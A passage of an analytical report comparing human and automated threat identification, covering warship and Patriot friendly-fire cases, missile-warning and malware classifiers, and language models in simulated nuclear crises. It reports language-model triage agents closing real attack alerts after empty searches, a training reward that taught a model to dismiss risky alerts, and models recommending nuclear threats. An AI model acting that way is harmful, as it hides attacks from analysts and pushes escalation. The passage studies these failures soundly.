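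The main failure was that the crew knew what the aircraft was and roughly where it was going, but not what it might do. Staff officers had briefed the ship that a deliberate attack on an American warship was unlikely but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger, and an intelligence message repeated this shortly before the attack. But Iraqi aircraft had flown two similar missions that morning without harming any American ship, and the crew seems to have been influenced more by those flights than by the briefings.

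They were right that any one flight was unlikely to end in an attack, but a radio warning has almost no downside, so even a small chance of attack justified giving one. The officer who said "No, wait" was as cautious about giving a warning as one should be about firing a missile.

The captain, Glenn Brindel, admitted deficiencies in the watch but wrote in a letter that the radars and electronics "did not function as advertised", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*. Sharp concluded that the combat system could have defended the ship if the crew had used it properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. The equipment that should have detected and tracked aircraft automatically was indeed out of order, but an operator followed the fighter by hand from 21:01 until the first missile hit. Faulty electronics may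 therefore explain why the crew learned about the missiles so late, but they don't explain why it did so little about the aircraft.

A very simple program could have sounded an alarm whenever an armed aircraft within missile range turned towards the ship. It would have sounded at 21:05, two minutes before the first launch, which was also when the tactical action officer noticed the turn. But it would also have sounded for many harmless flights, and it would have alerted the same officer, who thought an attack very unlikely.

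### The airliner that the Vincennes's crew saw descending

After the attack on the Stark, American commanders in the Gulf received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. The change made them less likely to fail to respond to another real attack, but more likely to act on a false alarm.

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and military aircraft. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Department of Defense inquiry, reported in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). He had the ship's second-by-second recordings of the airliner's position and height, and a record of every button the operators pressed.

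The first mistake was misidentifying the airliner. Military and civilian aircraft carry transponders that answer a radio query with a code. An operator on the Vincennes queried the airliner with a device that listened for answers from one distance at a time and did not follow the aircraft automatically. He left it set on the airport, and it received a single reply in a military code, probably from a fighter on the ground whose signal had travelled unusually far in that day's weather. The operator reported an F-14, though the ship's main system recorded only the civilian code that the airliner was sending.

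The label "F-14" also made a mistake seem less deadly, since the fighter carries two people and an airliner can carry hundreds. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else in the operations room challenged the label.

The second mistake is harder to understand. In the last half-minute or so before the captain decided to fire, a petty officer reported that the aircraft was descending, although it was climbing steadily and his own screen showed this. He repeated the report at every opportunity, eventually shouting. Three other people on watch also believed the aircraft was descending, but the inquiry could not tell whether they had reached this view independently. If they had only heard him say so, their agreement added no evidence.

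The captain's adviser on air defence passed the report on as fact. A glance at the console in front of him would have shown that it was wrong, but he said he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

Navy medical staff who studied the case suggested that the error was "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is already sure of the story misperceives whatever doesn't fit. The process that helps experts in Klein's recognition-primed decision model can also cause this error, because recognising a situation tells them what to expect next. Riley noticed that a contact had appeared where no bomber should. The petty officer was under far more stress and thought he saw a diving fighter because he expected one.

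The context was accurate, but it made things worse here by wrongly suggesting an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence had warned of an attack around the American holiday on 4 July, and the ship was already in a gun battle. The captain, Will Rogers, did show some restraint. He had said he would fire when the aircraft came within 20 miles, but he held off at that distance because it was emitting none of the radar signals he would have expected from an attacker.

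His superiors disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a dive may have been pivotal and issued a letter of censure to the air-defence adviser. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the altitude report had been decisive. He argued that the aircraft was heading for the ship and ignoring every warning, and that it could have attacked even from its true altitude. The Secretary of Defense sided with Crowe and withdrew the censure.

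Crist's view is more persuasive, because Rogers had just waited because he lacked evidence. But if Crowe was right, the most notorious human error of the day did not change the outcome, and a machine that sounded an alert with the correct altitude would not have saved the airliner.

Aegis, the ship's combat system, had performed as designed, and Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify types of aircraft. People had to do that, and the design gave them little help. The large screens that Rogers used did not show altitude. Crowe recommended adding a sign for "ascending" or "descending", which would require very little automation. A modern classifier would at least have started from the right altitude and code. It would still have had to estimate how strongly they indicated a civilian aircraft, since an attacker can also climb, follow an airway and send a civilian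 code.

### Patriot in 2003

In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the system misidentified the aircraft. Patriot is an American ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles, classifies them by how they fly, and recommends which to shoot at. It can also fire without a person approving each shot.

On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars. The battery's crew believed they were the target and fired, killing the Tornado's two airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams.

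The British board of inquiry, whose report the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found several contributing causes. The software's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad, because they covered the many types that exist around the world instead of the much smaller threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed as well, and the battery was still waiting for communications equipment that would have connected it to the wider picture of the airspace.

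The crew formally had discretion, but they had about a minute to decide, no second source of data, and training that had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A crew with more reason to doubt the system might have waited, though waiting would have looked suicidal to anyone who believed a missile was heading for their radar.

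Ten days later, a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had crews keep their launchers on standby, which gave people a chance to refuse to fire. When a ballistic missile seemed to be approaching, an officer ordered the launchers to be ready. There was no missile, but the system was in automatic mode, so making the launchers ready was enough for it to fire. The people involved did not realise that they had given up their chance to refuse.

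In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It said the system operated largely automatically, in a way designed for heavy missile attacks. But Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles during the war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board noted that with so many friendly aircraft in view, even a very unlikely failure could be expected to happen. It called for more supervision and control by the operators.

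### USS Gettysburg and the war with Iran

On 22 December 2024, the crew of the American cruiser USS Gettysburg faced almost the same problem as Riley. The Houthis, a Yemeni rebel group, had fired drones and cruise missiles at the carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts, and the carrier's own jets were in the air. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the Gettysburg's crew mistook one of these jets for another anti-ship missile and shot it down. The jet's pilot saw the ship's missile coming and at first assumed it was meant for a Houthi weapon. The Gettysburg also fired at a second jet, which narrowly escaped.

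The navy's investigation, published in December 2025, blamed the captain, whose decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose. It also concluded that action at several levels could have prevented the incident. The navy's statement, quoted by Janes, lists a lack of joint training with the carrier group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the navy's term for speaking up when a superior is about to make a mistake. Such backup was also missing on the Vincennes. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds rushed training and failed equipment.

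Cue recognition clearly failed, because someone mistook a jet for a missile. Awareness of context also failed, because an officer keeping track of the carrier's aircraft would have expected them to return. The extent of the equipment's contribution matters when comparing people with machines, because a crew working from bad data can make a human error that even a better crew would have made.

The verdict is much harsher than the one on the Vincennes, whose captain, in Crowe's opinion, had no other prudent choice. The navy may have been right both times. But inquiries judge whether people acted reasonably given what they knew, so they don't show how often such people are wrong.

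The 2026 war with Iran has added two confirmed cases. On the third day of the war, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones, according to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) by CENTCOM, the US command for the region. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the US Congressional Research Service also lists the losses as friendly fire.

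Accounts conflict over what shot down three US F-15Es in Kuwait. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, people familiar with the matter blame at least one Kuwaiti fighter. According to initial reports in TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026), a single jet fired three missiles while Iranian drones were crossing into Kuwait. But New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* says a Kuwaiti Patriot is generally accepted as the cause, and treats the case as a warning about software. It would not be one if a pilot misidentified the aircraft and fired three times. The case can't count as evidence against machines until investigators establish which weapon fired and who or what chose the target.

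On 4 December 2026, an American aircraft brought down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, after Iranian forces had launched drones and missiles at ships in the area. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) quotes a preliminary military assessment that attributes the loss to "incorrect targeting". *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has adopted that phrase in place of "friendly fire". The phrase does not establish the cause, and the full investigation is still open.

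### Why the cases give no error rates

On the Stark and the Vincennes, the instruments had the important facts right, but people's expectations kept them from using those facts. The Patriot error came instead from the software's designers, who had defined "missile" so broadly that a friendly aircraft met the criteria. The petty officer on the Vincennes might have read the same screen correctly on a quieter day, whereas every Patriot battery with the same software would have been liable to misclassify a similar flight until somebody changed the criteria.

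This difference affects how useful a second opinion is. Riley had just enough time to check his hunch against a height radar. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had only the computer's classification, so asking them to approve the shot added no information. On the Vincennes, software could have helped by checking the crew's judgment.

Among the cases with a known cause, people misjudged the contact on three ships and judged it correctly on one, while Patriot was wrong twice. These counts can't show whether people or Patriot are more accurate because, like the famous nuclear alarms, these are the cases that attracted attention, and a crew that correctly ignores an airliner doesn't prompt an inquiry. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the area's air traffic control in a single week of July 1988, according to Fogarty's inquiry, and American ships must have left alone nearly all of those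 within their reach.

Patriot is the only case here with anything like a denominator, and the result depends heavily on which denominator is used. Two friendly aircraft were lost in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so on those figures 18 per cent of their targets were friendly. Neither figure is the classifier's error rate. Many sorties never came near a battery, others passed several, and the Defense Science Board put the number of possible sightings in the millions. Both figures also combine the software's mistakes with those of the people who approved a shot or left the system in automatic mode.

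A fair comparison would give people and software the same recorded contacts, including harmless ones, and score both against what each contact turned out to be. The Vincennes tapes show that warships already kept suitable records in 1988. The comparison would also have to recreate the gun battle, or at least its noise and fear, because the petty officer's screen was easy to read.

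## How learned systems sort alerts, and how well

A fair comparison between people and software needs recorded cases with known answers, and American missile-warning satellites have produced many. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, reports that US Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. These figures imply five or six real events a month, but the main warning base handles at least that many missiles in one quiet shift, so the two figures probably count different things. The Space Force is paying for software that learns from old tracks (series of detections that the system treats as one moving object) to remove false ones before an operator sees them.

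### How a classifier learns

Software that sorts cases into categories is a classifier. Most classifiers learn in roughly this way:

1. Engineers collect past tracks and label each one "real" or "false", according to what it turned out to be.
2. They describe each track by a set of numbers, called features. The Space Force's software uses dozens, including motion, speed and altitude.
3. The program combines the features into a score, using adjustable numbers called weights. The first scores are little better than guesses.
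4. A training procedure compares each score with the label and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It goes through the whole collection many times.
5. Engineers test the program on tracks that they kept out of training, and choose a threshold. Tracks that score above it go to the operator.

According to Sodders, a trial on more than 100,000 recorded tracks removed 80 per cent of the false ones without discarding any real event. *Ground Systems*, a page by the contractor Northrop Grumman, puts the reduction at 70 per cent. With the usual mix of false and real tracks, even the higher figure would leave operators with 240 false tracks for every real one. Sodders does not give the number of real tracks in the trial. If the mix was the usual one, there were about 83, and by the rule of three, a filter that discards up to 3.6 per cent of real launches could still have discarded none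 in the trial.

A small public example shows how much a classifier depends on its stored cases. In *Machine Learning for Launch Assessment*, Dichter took the altitude and speed of 122 rocket launches from public webcasts. The program compares a new launch with every stored one, stretching or compressing time so that the curves line up as closely as possible. It gives the new launch the most common label among the three closest matches. It misidentified the rocket type in about 12 per cent of tests, and the destination equally often.

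It did much better on suborbital flights, which are the most like a missile's. It identified 98 per cent of them from a single observation, and all of them with 20 seconds of data. But the collection held only nine suborbital launches, and the 100,000 tests reused them repeatedly. Dichter also found that errors are more likely when a launch follows an unusual path, because the program has nothing similar to compare it with.

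Little else is public. In *Exo-atmospheric Discrimination of Thrust Termination Debris and Missile Segments* (1998), Resch reported that a neural network had picked out the part of a missile that carries the warhead in 97 per cent of 90 simulated cases. A contractor's summary of radar work for the US Missile Defense Agency, reposted by Inknowvation, mentions only a successful demonstration on a "surrogate problem". *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) lists 32 datasets that researchers can use, one of which contains 91,021 satellite images showing aircraft and missiles as small spots. According to Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, the Space Force's filter was due to enter service in 2025. There seem to be no public figures on how often it has discarded a real launch since then.

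### What the confidence score means

A classifier usually reports its answer with a confidence score, which looks like a probability. Inside the program, each category $i$ first receives a raw score $z_i$, which can be any number. A standard formula called softmax then converts the raw scores:

$$\text{confidence in category } i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If "launch" has a raw score of 3 and "glare" has 0, the confidence in a launch is 20.1 divided by 21.1, or 95 per cent. Like probabilities, the results always lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. But as *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) explains, the formula does not ensure that they match how often the classifier is right.

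A classifier is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 95 per cent of the tracks it scores at 95 per cent turn out to be launches. Engineers check this by grouping test cases by score and counting how many in each group were real launches. Modern neural networks are often overconfident. A common repair, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by the same number before the softmax step. Dividing by 2 would lower the 95 per cent in the example to 82 per cent. This changes the stated confidence but not which category is most likely.

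Engineers choose the divisor using cases with known outcomes, so the repair may fail when new cases differ from those. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites 2019 research in which calibration got worse under such changes even where accuracy partly held up.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured how this happens over time in computer security. Canale trained a classifier on three months of software samples and followed it for the next eleven. Throughout, it scored a random malicious file higher than a random harmless one at least 99.86 per cent of the time. But a threshold meant to flag 0.1 per cent of harmless files flagged 0.35 per cent in one month and 0.62 per cent in another. At the second rate, a warning crew would see about six times the expected number of false alarms, even though the classifier was still nearly perfect by the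 usual measure, which is ranking. Monthly retraining kept detection high, but it requires a steady supply of new cases with known answers.

### When new cases differ from the old ones

Another of Canale's malware classifiers, a neural network, failed more badly. It read the raw bytes of Windows programs from a collection of 184,103 real files. On familiar software, it caught 99.92 per cent of the malware and flagged only 0.1 per cent of harmless files.

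Canale then withheld from training a family of harmless programs built with a particular set of Microsoft tools, and tested the network on them. The network gave 18 per cent of these programs a malware score above 0.999. To flag no more than 1 per cent of them, Canale would have had to set the threshold so high that the network caught no malware.

As a shortcut, the network had learned to rely on traces of the tools used to build a program, because in its training data those tools were a good guide to whether the program was malicious. It then mistook something harmless that was missing from that data for an attack, and its score did not indicate any uncertainty. This problem is called distribution shift, and a learned system might have had the same problem with the sunlight of 1983.

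A different model, which used facts about each file's structure instead of its raw bytes, still caught 99.2 per cent of the malware in the same test. The choice of features can make a system much more robust, but it does not guarantee robustness. A structural model for Mac software fell from nearly perfect to little better than chance when the malware began to use a different file format.

Genuine signals can be unfamiliar too. *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector* (2026) added 15,000 artificial signals to the input of software that looks for radio signals from other civilisations. The detector missed signals whose shape it had not learned. It also became worse at finding familiar signals as they grew brighter, although a person would expect brighter signals to be easier to find. Test launches provide good examples of the shape of an ordinary missile plume,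 but hundreds of plumes rising together might be new to a detector in ways nobody has checked.

Northrop Grumman adds new weapons to its system's training data. John Stengel, who directs the programme, told C4ISRNET that this keeps the system up to date as countries modify their missiles. The method works once somebody has observed the new weapon. If the weapon's first flight is part of an attack, the system has to handle it without having been trained on it.

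### Noticing that an input is unfamiliar

Officers who distrust the warning system often do so because something looks wrong, even if they can't name the fault. Engineers have tried to build a similar check by having software measure how much an input differs from the data the software was trained on.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that the most popular methods measure something other than whether an input is unfamiliar. Some methods treat low confidence as a sign of unfamiliarity. But a classifier may be unsure about a faint plume behind thin cloud even if it has seen thousands like it, and such a check would not have flagged the 18 per cent of harmless files that scored above 0.999. Other methods measure how far an input lies from the training examples in the network's internal description of it. That description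 keeps mainly what helps to separate the known categories, so it may leave out whatever makes a new case different. Li and colleagues found that larger models and more data don't remove the problem.

*Known Meets Unknown* (2025) tries a third approach, which makes small changes to the classifier's weights and checks whether its answer changes. A change suggests that the input is unfamiliar. The method works less well when an unknown input closely resembles a known category, which the paper attributes to the overlap between the two rather than to a flaw in the measurement.

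Such checks should therefore be good at catching crude faults like the faulty chip of June 1980, which produced missile counts unlike any launch on record. The checks would be less dependable against sunlight that looks like a rocket plume.

A correct warning that an input is unfamiliar doesn't settle what to do next, because the cause could be a broken sensor or a new enemy weapon. *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs* (2026) uses unfamiliarity to find targets, since an object differs from the background the system has learned. An officer who suspects a fault has usually also thought of a reason for it, as Petrov did when he considered how new his satellites were.

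### Asking several models

Another substitute for doubt is to run several models and check whether they agree, since a mistake made by only one of them should show up as a disagreement. Averaging their outputs can also improve calibration. According to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), the large 2019 study of changing data found that groups of models stayed calibrated where repairs to a single model fell short.

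The benefit depends on how far the models make the same mistakes. Suppose $n$ models are equally accurate and every pair of them has errors with correlation $\rho$, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. Averaging them removes as much random error as averaging this many independent models:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by language models from three companies on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three models are equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters, and a thousand models with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 1.3. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations between 0.1 and 0.3. At a correlation of 0.2, three people are equivalent to 2.1 independent forecasters.

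Using more varied models helps somewhat. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), which used reasoning problems, the correlation was 0.68 when one model answered repeatedly, 0.52 among models from the same family and 0.47 across families. A majority vote can still be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer and so outvoted the correct one.

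Comparing models therefore catches mistakes that only one of them makes, but not those that come from shared data. Models trained on the same satellite archive would all lack examples of the same unusual reflections. Warning crews can share blind spots too, but the figures for forecasters suggest that people's errors overlap less.

### Checking another sensor

A separate sensor, such as a radar that checks a satellite, can catch an error that every model shares. Searches for alien radio signals use a similar check, in which the telescope repeatedly points at a star and then away from it. A signal from the star should disappear when the telescope turns away, while interference from Earth may remain.

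The detector in the 2026 test read only the recordings made while the telescope pointed at the star, so it could classify a signal by its appearance but not by its origin. It flagged one kind of interference about as readily as real signals. Each set of recordings already contained the data needed to tell the two apart, but the filter the researchers added, which simply compared the averages of the on-star and off-star recordings, was too crude to do so. It removed the false alarms only by removing the real detections as well.

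Canale measured the benefit of a better comparison in a simulated company network. One version of the system linked signals about the same person or machine from different parts of the network, and another kept them separate. With the same number of false alarms, linking raised the share of attacks found from 62 to 81 per cent among those that left traces in at least two layers of the network, but only from 63 to 66 per cent among those visible in just one.

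The links also have to be correct. One version of Canale's system produced 64 per cent more false alarms without its list of who owned which device. A missile-warning system similarly has to determine whether a plume seen by a satellite and a radar track minutes later come from the same missile.

Designers can write the rules for such matching by hand or have a system learn them. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, doubts that there is enough clean data from different military sensors to train such a system. That is plausible for battlefields, which use many kinds of sensor. Getting training data is less of an obstacle in missile warning, where satellites and radars can observe the same test launch.

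### Passing the case to a person

Deferral means that the system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. The simplest design uses two thresholds to dismiss tracks with very low scores, report those with very high scores as launches, and leave the rest to the operator. The Space Force's filter seems to include something similar. Stengel told C4ISRNET that if there is doubt that an object is a missile, the filter will show it to the operator, who can decide.

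Deferral works when low confidence goes with a high chance of error. It can't catch confident mistakes, and some systems state a confidence that carries no information. Canale trained a small language model to sort security alerts, using example answers that all gave a confidence of 0.9, and the model learned to state 0.9 every time. It was allowed to dismiss an alert only at 0.9 or above, so this rule never blocked a dismissal. In one test, 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on the model's verdict disappeared from the analysts' queue. Canale recommends calculating confidence from the probability the model assigns to its verdict, rather than reading it from the model's text, but has not tested this.

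A system should also defer when the evidence is too thin for anyone to answer. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* notes that most research on calibration changes how an input looks but leaves the answer in it, rather than removing the information. A well-designed warning system would report radar data as missing until the radars can detect a missile. But if it passed the case to the crew, they would lack the same information.

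### What happens with security alerts

Computer security is the nearest field in which systems sort huge numbers of alerts and researchers know the right answers. Large organisations employ analysts to read alerts about possible intrusions. Most of these alerts are harmless, but if an analyst mistakes a real attack for a harmless alert and closes it, analysts may never look at it again.

Canale simulated a 200-employee company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems, with 35 sources of log data and 26 types of attack. The simulation also included innocent activity that resembles an attack, such as an engineer responding to an emergency. Ordinary software reduced about 420,000 events a day to 85 alerts by adding up weak signals about the same person or machine. A language model then read each alert with its evidence and closed those it judged harmless.

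| Setup in Canale's simulation | Attacks found | False positives a day |
|---|---|---|
| Basic detection, no language model | 53% | 32.7 |
| Basic detection, Gemini Flash-Lite closes alerts | 30% | 2.7 |
| Basic detection, Gemini 4 closes alerts | 37% | 3.3 |
| Improved detection, no language model | 61% | 17.8 |
| Improved detection, Gemini 4 under a fixed policy | 61% | 5.8 |
| The same, on three new simulated periods | 57% | 5.8 |

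Without the fixed policy, the language models removed about 90 per cent of the false positives, but they also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks (31 to 44 per cent). Under the policy, high-risk alerts went straight to analysts, and Gemini 4 could close other alerts only with a stated confidence of at least 90 per cent that they were harmless. The full system found 61 per cent of attacks, with 5.8 false positives a day. Of the 127 attacks found by the detection stage, 25 depended on the model's decision, and it missed none of them. On the new periods, it missed 4 of 23.

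Canale credits the policy, but the study's comparisons suggest that the improved detection stage mattered more. On one simulated run, Gemini 4 kept 37 per cent of attacks when it ran after the basic stage and 67 per cent when it ran after the improved one, with the same number of false positives. It still wrongly closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, but the improved stage had raised several alerts for each attack, so another one always reached the analysts. Missile warning has some of this redundancy, since a missile that the software dismissed on satellite data should still appear on radar, though minutes later.

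The 61 per cent is an average of two very different results. Canale had tuned the detection rules on some types of attack and set others aside. The system found 88 per cent of the familiar types and 17 per cent of the others. Most of that loss occurred before the language model received any input, so a better model would not have recovered it. These figures come from a simulation in which every part of the network kept complete logs. On one real set of login records, with no other logs to compare, Canale's systems found the attackers only once within a limit of 100 false positives a day.

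Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, studied the last stage in more detail. They replayed four days of recorded network data and gave a language model 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from attacks. The model could search the surrounding records before deciding. Across five common ways of organising its work, it missed between 40.4 and 70.2 per cent of the attack alerts. The model was GPT-4.1, from April 2025, so its age may explain some of the misses, though Canale's 31 per cent came from the newer Gemini 4.

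Transcripts showed that when the model's searches found nothing, it usually treated this as evidence that the alert was harmless. Under one method, it dismissed 98.6 per cent of attack alerts after empty searches, against 30.3 per cent when at least one search found something. An officer who took comfort too early from an empty radar screen would be making the same mistake. Asking the model to review its own answer made the results worse. One form of review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong.

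Tsegai and colleagues then divided the work among three copies of the model. The first gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, the second challenges that verdict without seeing the first one's reasoning, and the third decides. The third may dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence of innocent activity or the search has been thorough. This version missed 3.1 per cent of attack alerts and sent 18.4 per cent of all alerts to analysts. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, likewise found that a structured investigation beat the same model working alone, though they tested only two half-hour stretches of data.

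The improvement is real, but the test was easier than it sounds. Two detection rules, both about errors on a web server, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts in the sample and none of the harmless ones. A program that simply forwarded every alert from those two rules would have missed only 2.2 per cent of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms. However, its author would have needed to know beforehand which rules signalled attacks, while the language model worked without that information. In a second scenario, with a wider range of attacks, the new design missed 1 attack alert in 20.

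### Restraint as a training reward

Canale's work also shows how training can set a decision threshold without anyone stating it. Canale further trained the small language model by trial and error, scoring each decision. Closing a false alarm earned 1 point, and closing an attack lost 1. Sending an attack to an analyst earned half a point, and sending a false alarm earned nothing.

If an alert has probability $p$ of being an attack, closing it earns $1 - 2p$ points on average, and sending it on earns $0.5p$. Closing earns more points whenever $p$ is below 0.4. The scoring therefore rewarded the model for closing an alert with a 39 per cent chance of being an attack, a policy few security managers would choose.

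After this training, the model wrongly closed between 43 and 86 per cent of attack alerts of types it had not seen, up from 36 per cent. Canale thinks the model had learned the incentive but could not confirm this, because its stated confidence never varied. Making the penalty for closing an attack five times larger should have lowered the threshold to about 15 per cent, but two runs gave mixed results. Designers can therefore reward restraint, but they have to measure whether the trained system acts with it.

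### How far security resembles missile warning

The divided system of Tsegai and colleagues took about 13 seconds per alert, which would fit within the three minutes a warning crew has, so speed is not the main difference.

Attacks are far more common in the security tests than real launches are among satellite tracks. Canale's 200 employees faced dozens of attacks a day, and 18 per cent of the alerts in the other study came from attacks. Tsegai and colleagues' system wrongly passed on 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts. At the same error rate, with 1,200 false satellite tracks for every real one, it would show the crew about 14 false tracks for each real launch.

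A crew could handle that, and passing on a doubtful track takes up only a little attention. The same is true in security, where both studies made their systems safer by making alerts harder to dismiss. Higher up the chain of command, passing on doubtful alerts by default becomes dangerous, because doing so could help start a war.

Canale's 88 per cent for familiar attacks is the better comparison for recognising a single plume, which test launches have made familiar. The 17 per cent for unfamiliar attacks is the more relevant warning when the officer must judge the pattern of a whole attack, since there are no real examples to learn from. Neither figure would apply exactly to missiles, because security attacks vary in ways that missiles do not.

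## Language models tested in simulated crises

Unlike the filters that sort satellite tracks, which work on measurements, language models work mainly on text, so researchers test them by describing a crisis in writing and asking what a government should do. The description usually presents the facts as settled, for example that an enemy has already destroyed half of the country's nuclear weapons. It contains no rocket plume to recognise and gives little reason to suspect a faulty sensor, so these tests mainly provide evidence about context and restraint.

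These tests matter for early warning even if nobody lets a model launch weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. However, models already advise human strategists, according to Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who ran the best-known of these tests and spoke to Axios for *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). A model that summarised an alert for an officer would have to judge which facts were alarming.

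### Threats and strikes

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by two experts in international relations. In 76 of these, a nuclear-armed country has to decide how far to escalate. The model can recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers varied which country was deciding, added alarming sentences to some versions, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

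In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 to 23 per cent for Zhipu's GLM-4.7. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats can still do harm, because they give the other side's warning officers a reason to think an attack more likely when an alarm appears on their screens.

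The rate also depended on which country the model was advising. It averaged 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. The difference could reflect prejudice or a sensible use of context, since countries have different nuclear policies. In a sample the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

Jensen and colleagues did not mark any answer as correct. Experts can disagree sharply about such questions, so a fair standard would need answers from a wide range of people, which the researchers did not collect. Without such a standard, nobody can say that a model with a rate of 23 per cent has worse judgement than one with a rate of 8 per cent. The fixed options also left out asking for more information, which a warning officer often needs to do.

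### Different answers to the same question

All five runs gave the same answer to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the least consistent, and 78 per cent of its nuclear answers were to questions for which it recommended a non-nuclear option in another run. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent, giving the same answer in every run to 72 per cent of questions, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

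Earlier models were also inconsistent when they could answer freely. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models to advise a president during a crisis near Taiwan. They scored the differences among 20 answers at a time, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, and changing the meaning gave 0.37. All five models scored well above what rewording alone would produce.

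That score can exaggerate the danger. In one pair of GPT-4 answers that scored 0.73, both recommended talks through the United Nations. One also recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer, while the other recommended letting sailors use flares and sound cannons against boats that threatened them. Neither plan starts a war. The benchmark gives better evidence of a serious problem by counting how often a model switches between nuclear and non-nuclear options.

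People are inconsistent too, as Goldberg's psychologists were, and a model's random variation is easy to reduce. Within the three minutes a warning crew has, software could ask a model the same question many times and report how often it gave each answer. Repeating the question would not remove the effect of its wording, though. When Shrivastava and colleagues turned off the models' deliberate randomness and rephrased the question without changing its meaning, the advice still varied.

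Wording that adds pressure can also change some models' choices. For some versions of the benchmark's scenarios, the researchers added a sentence saying that the crisis threatened the country's survival and another raising a strategic nuclear strike as an option. Together these raised the rate of nuclear threats and use by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, with no significant effect on the other five models. The researchers always added both sentences together, so the effect of each is unknown. A threat to survival can be a good reason to accept more risk, and a much better one than hearing that somebody favours a nuclear strike. The sentence about a strike resembles the shouted reports on the Vincennes, which added pressure but no new evidence.

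### What changed under a deadline

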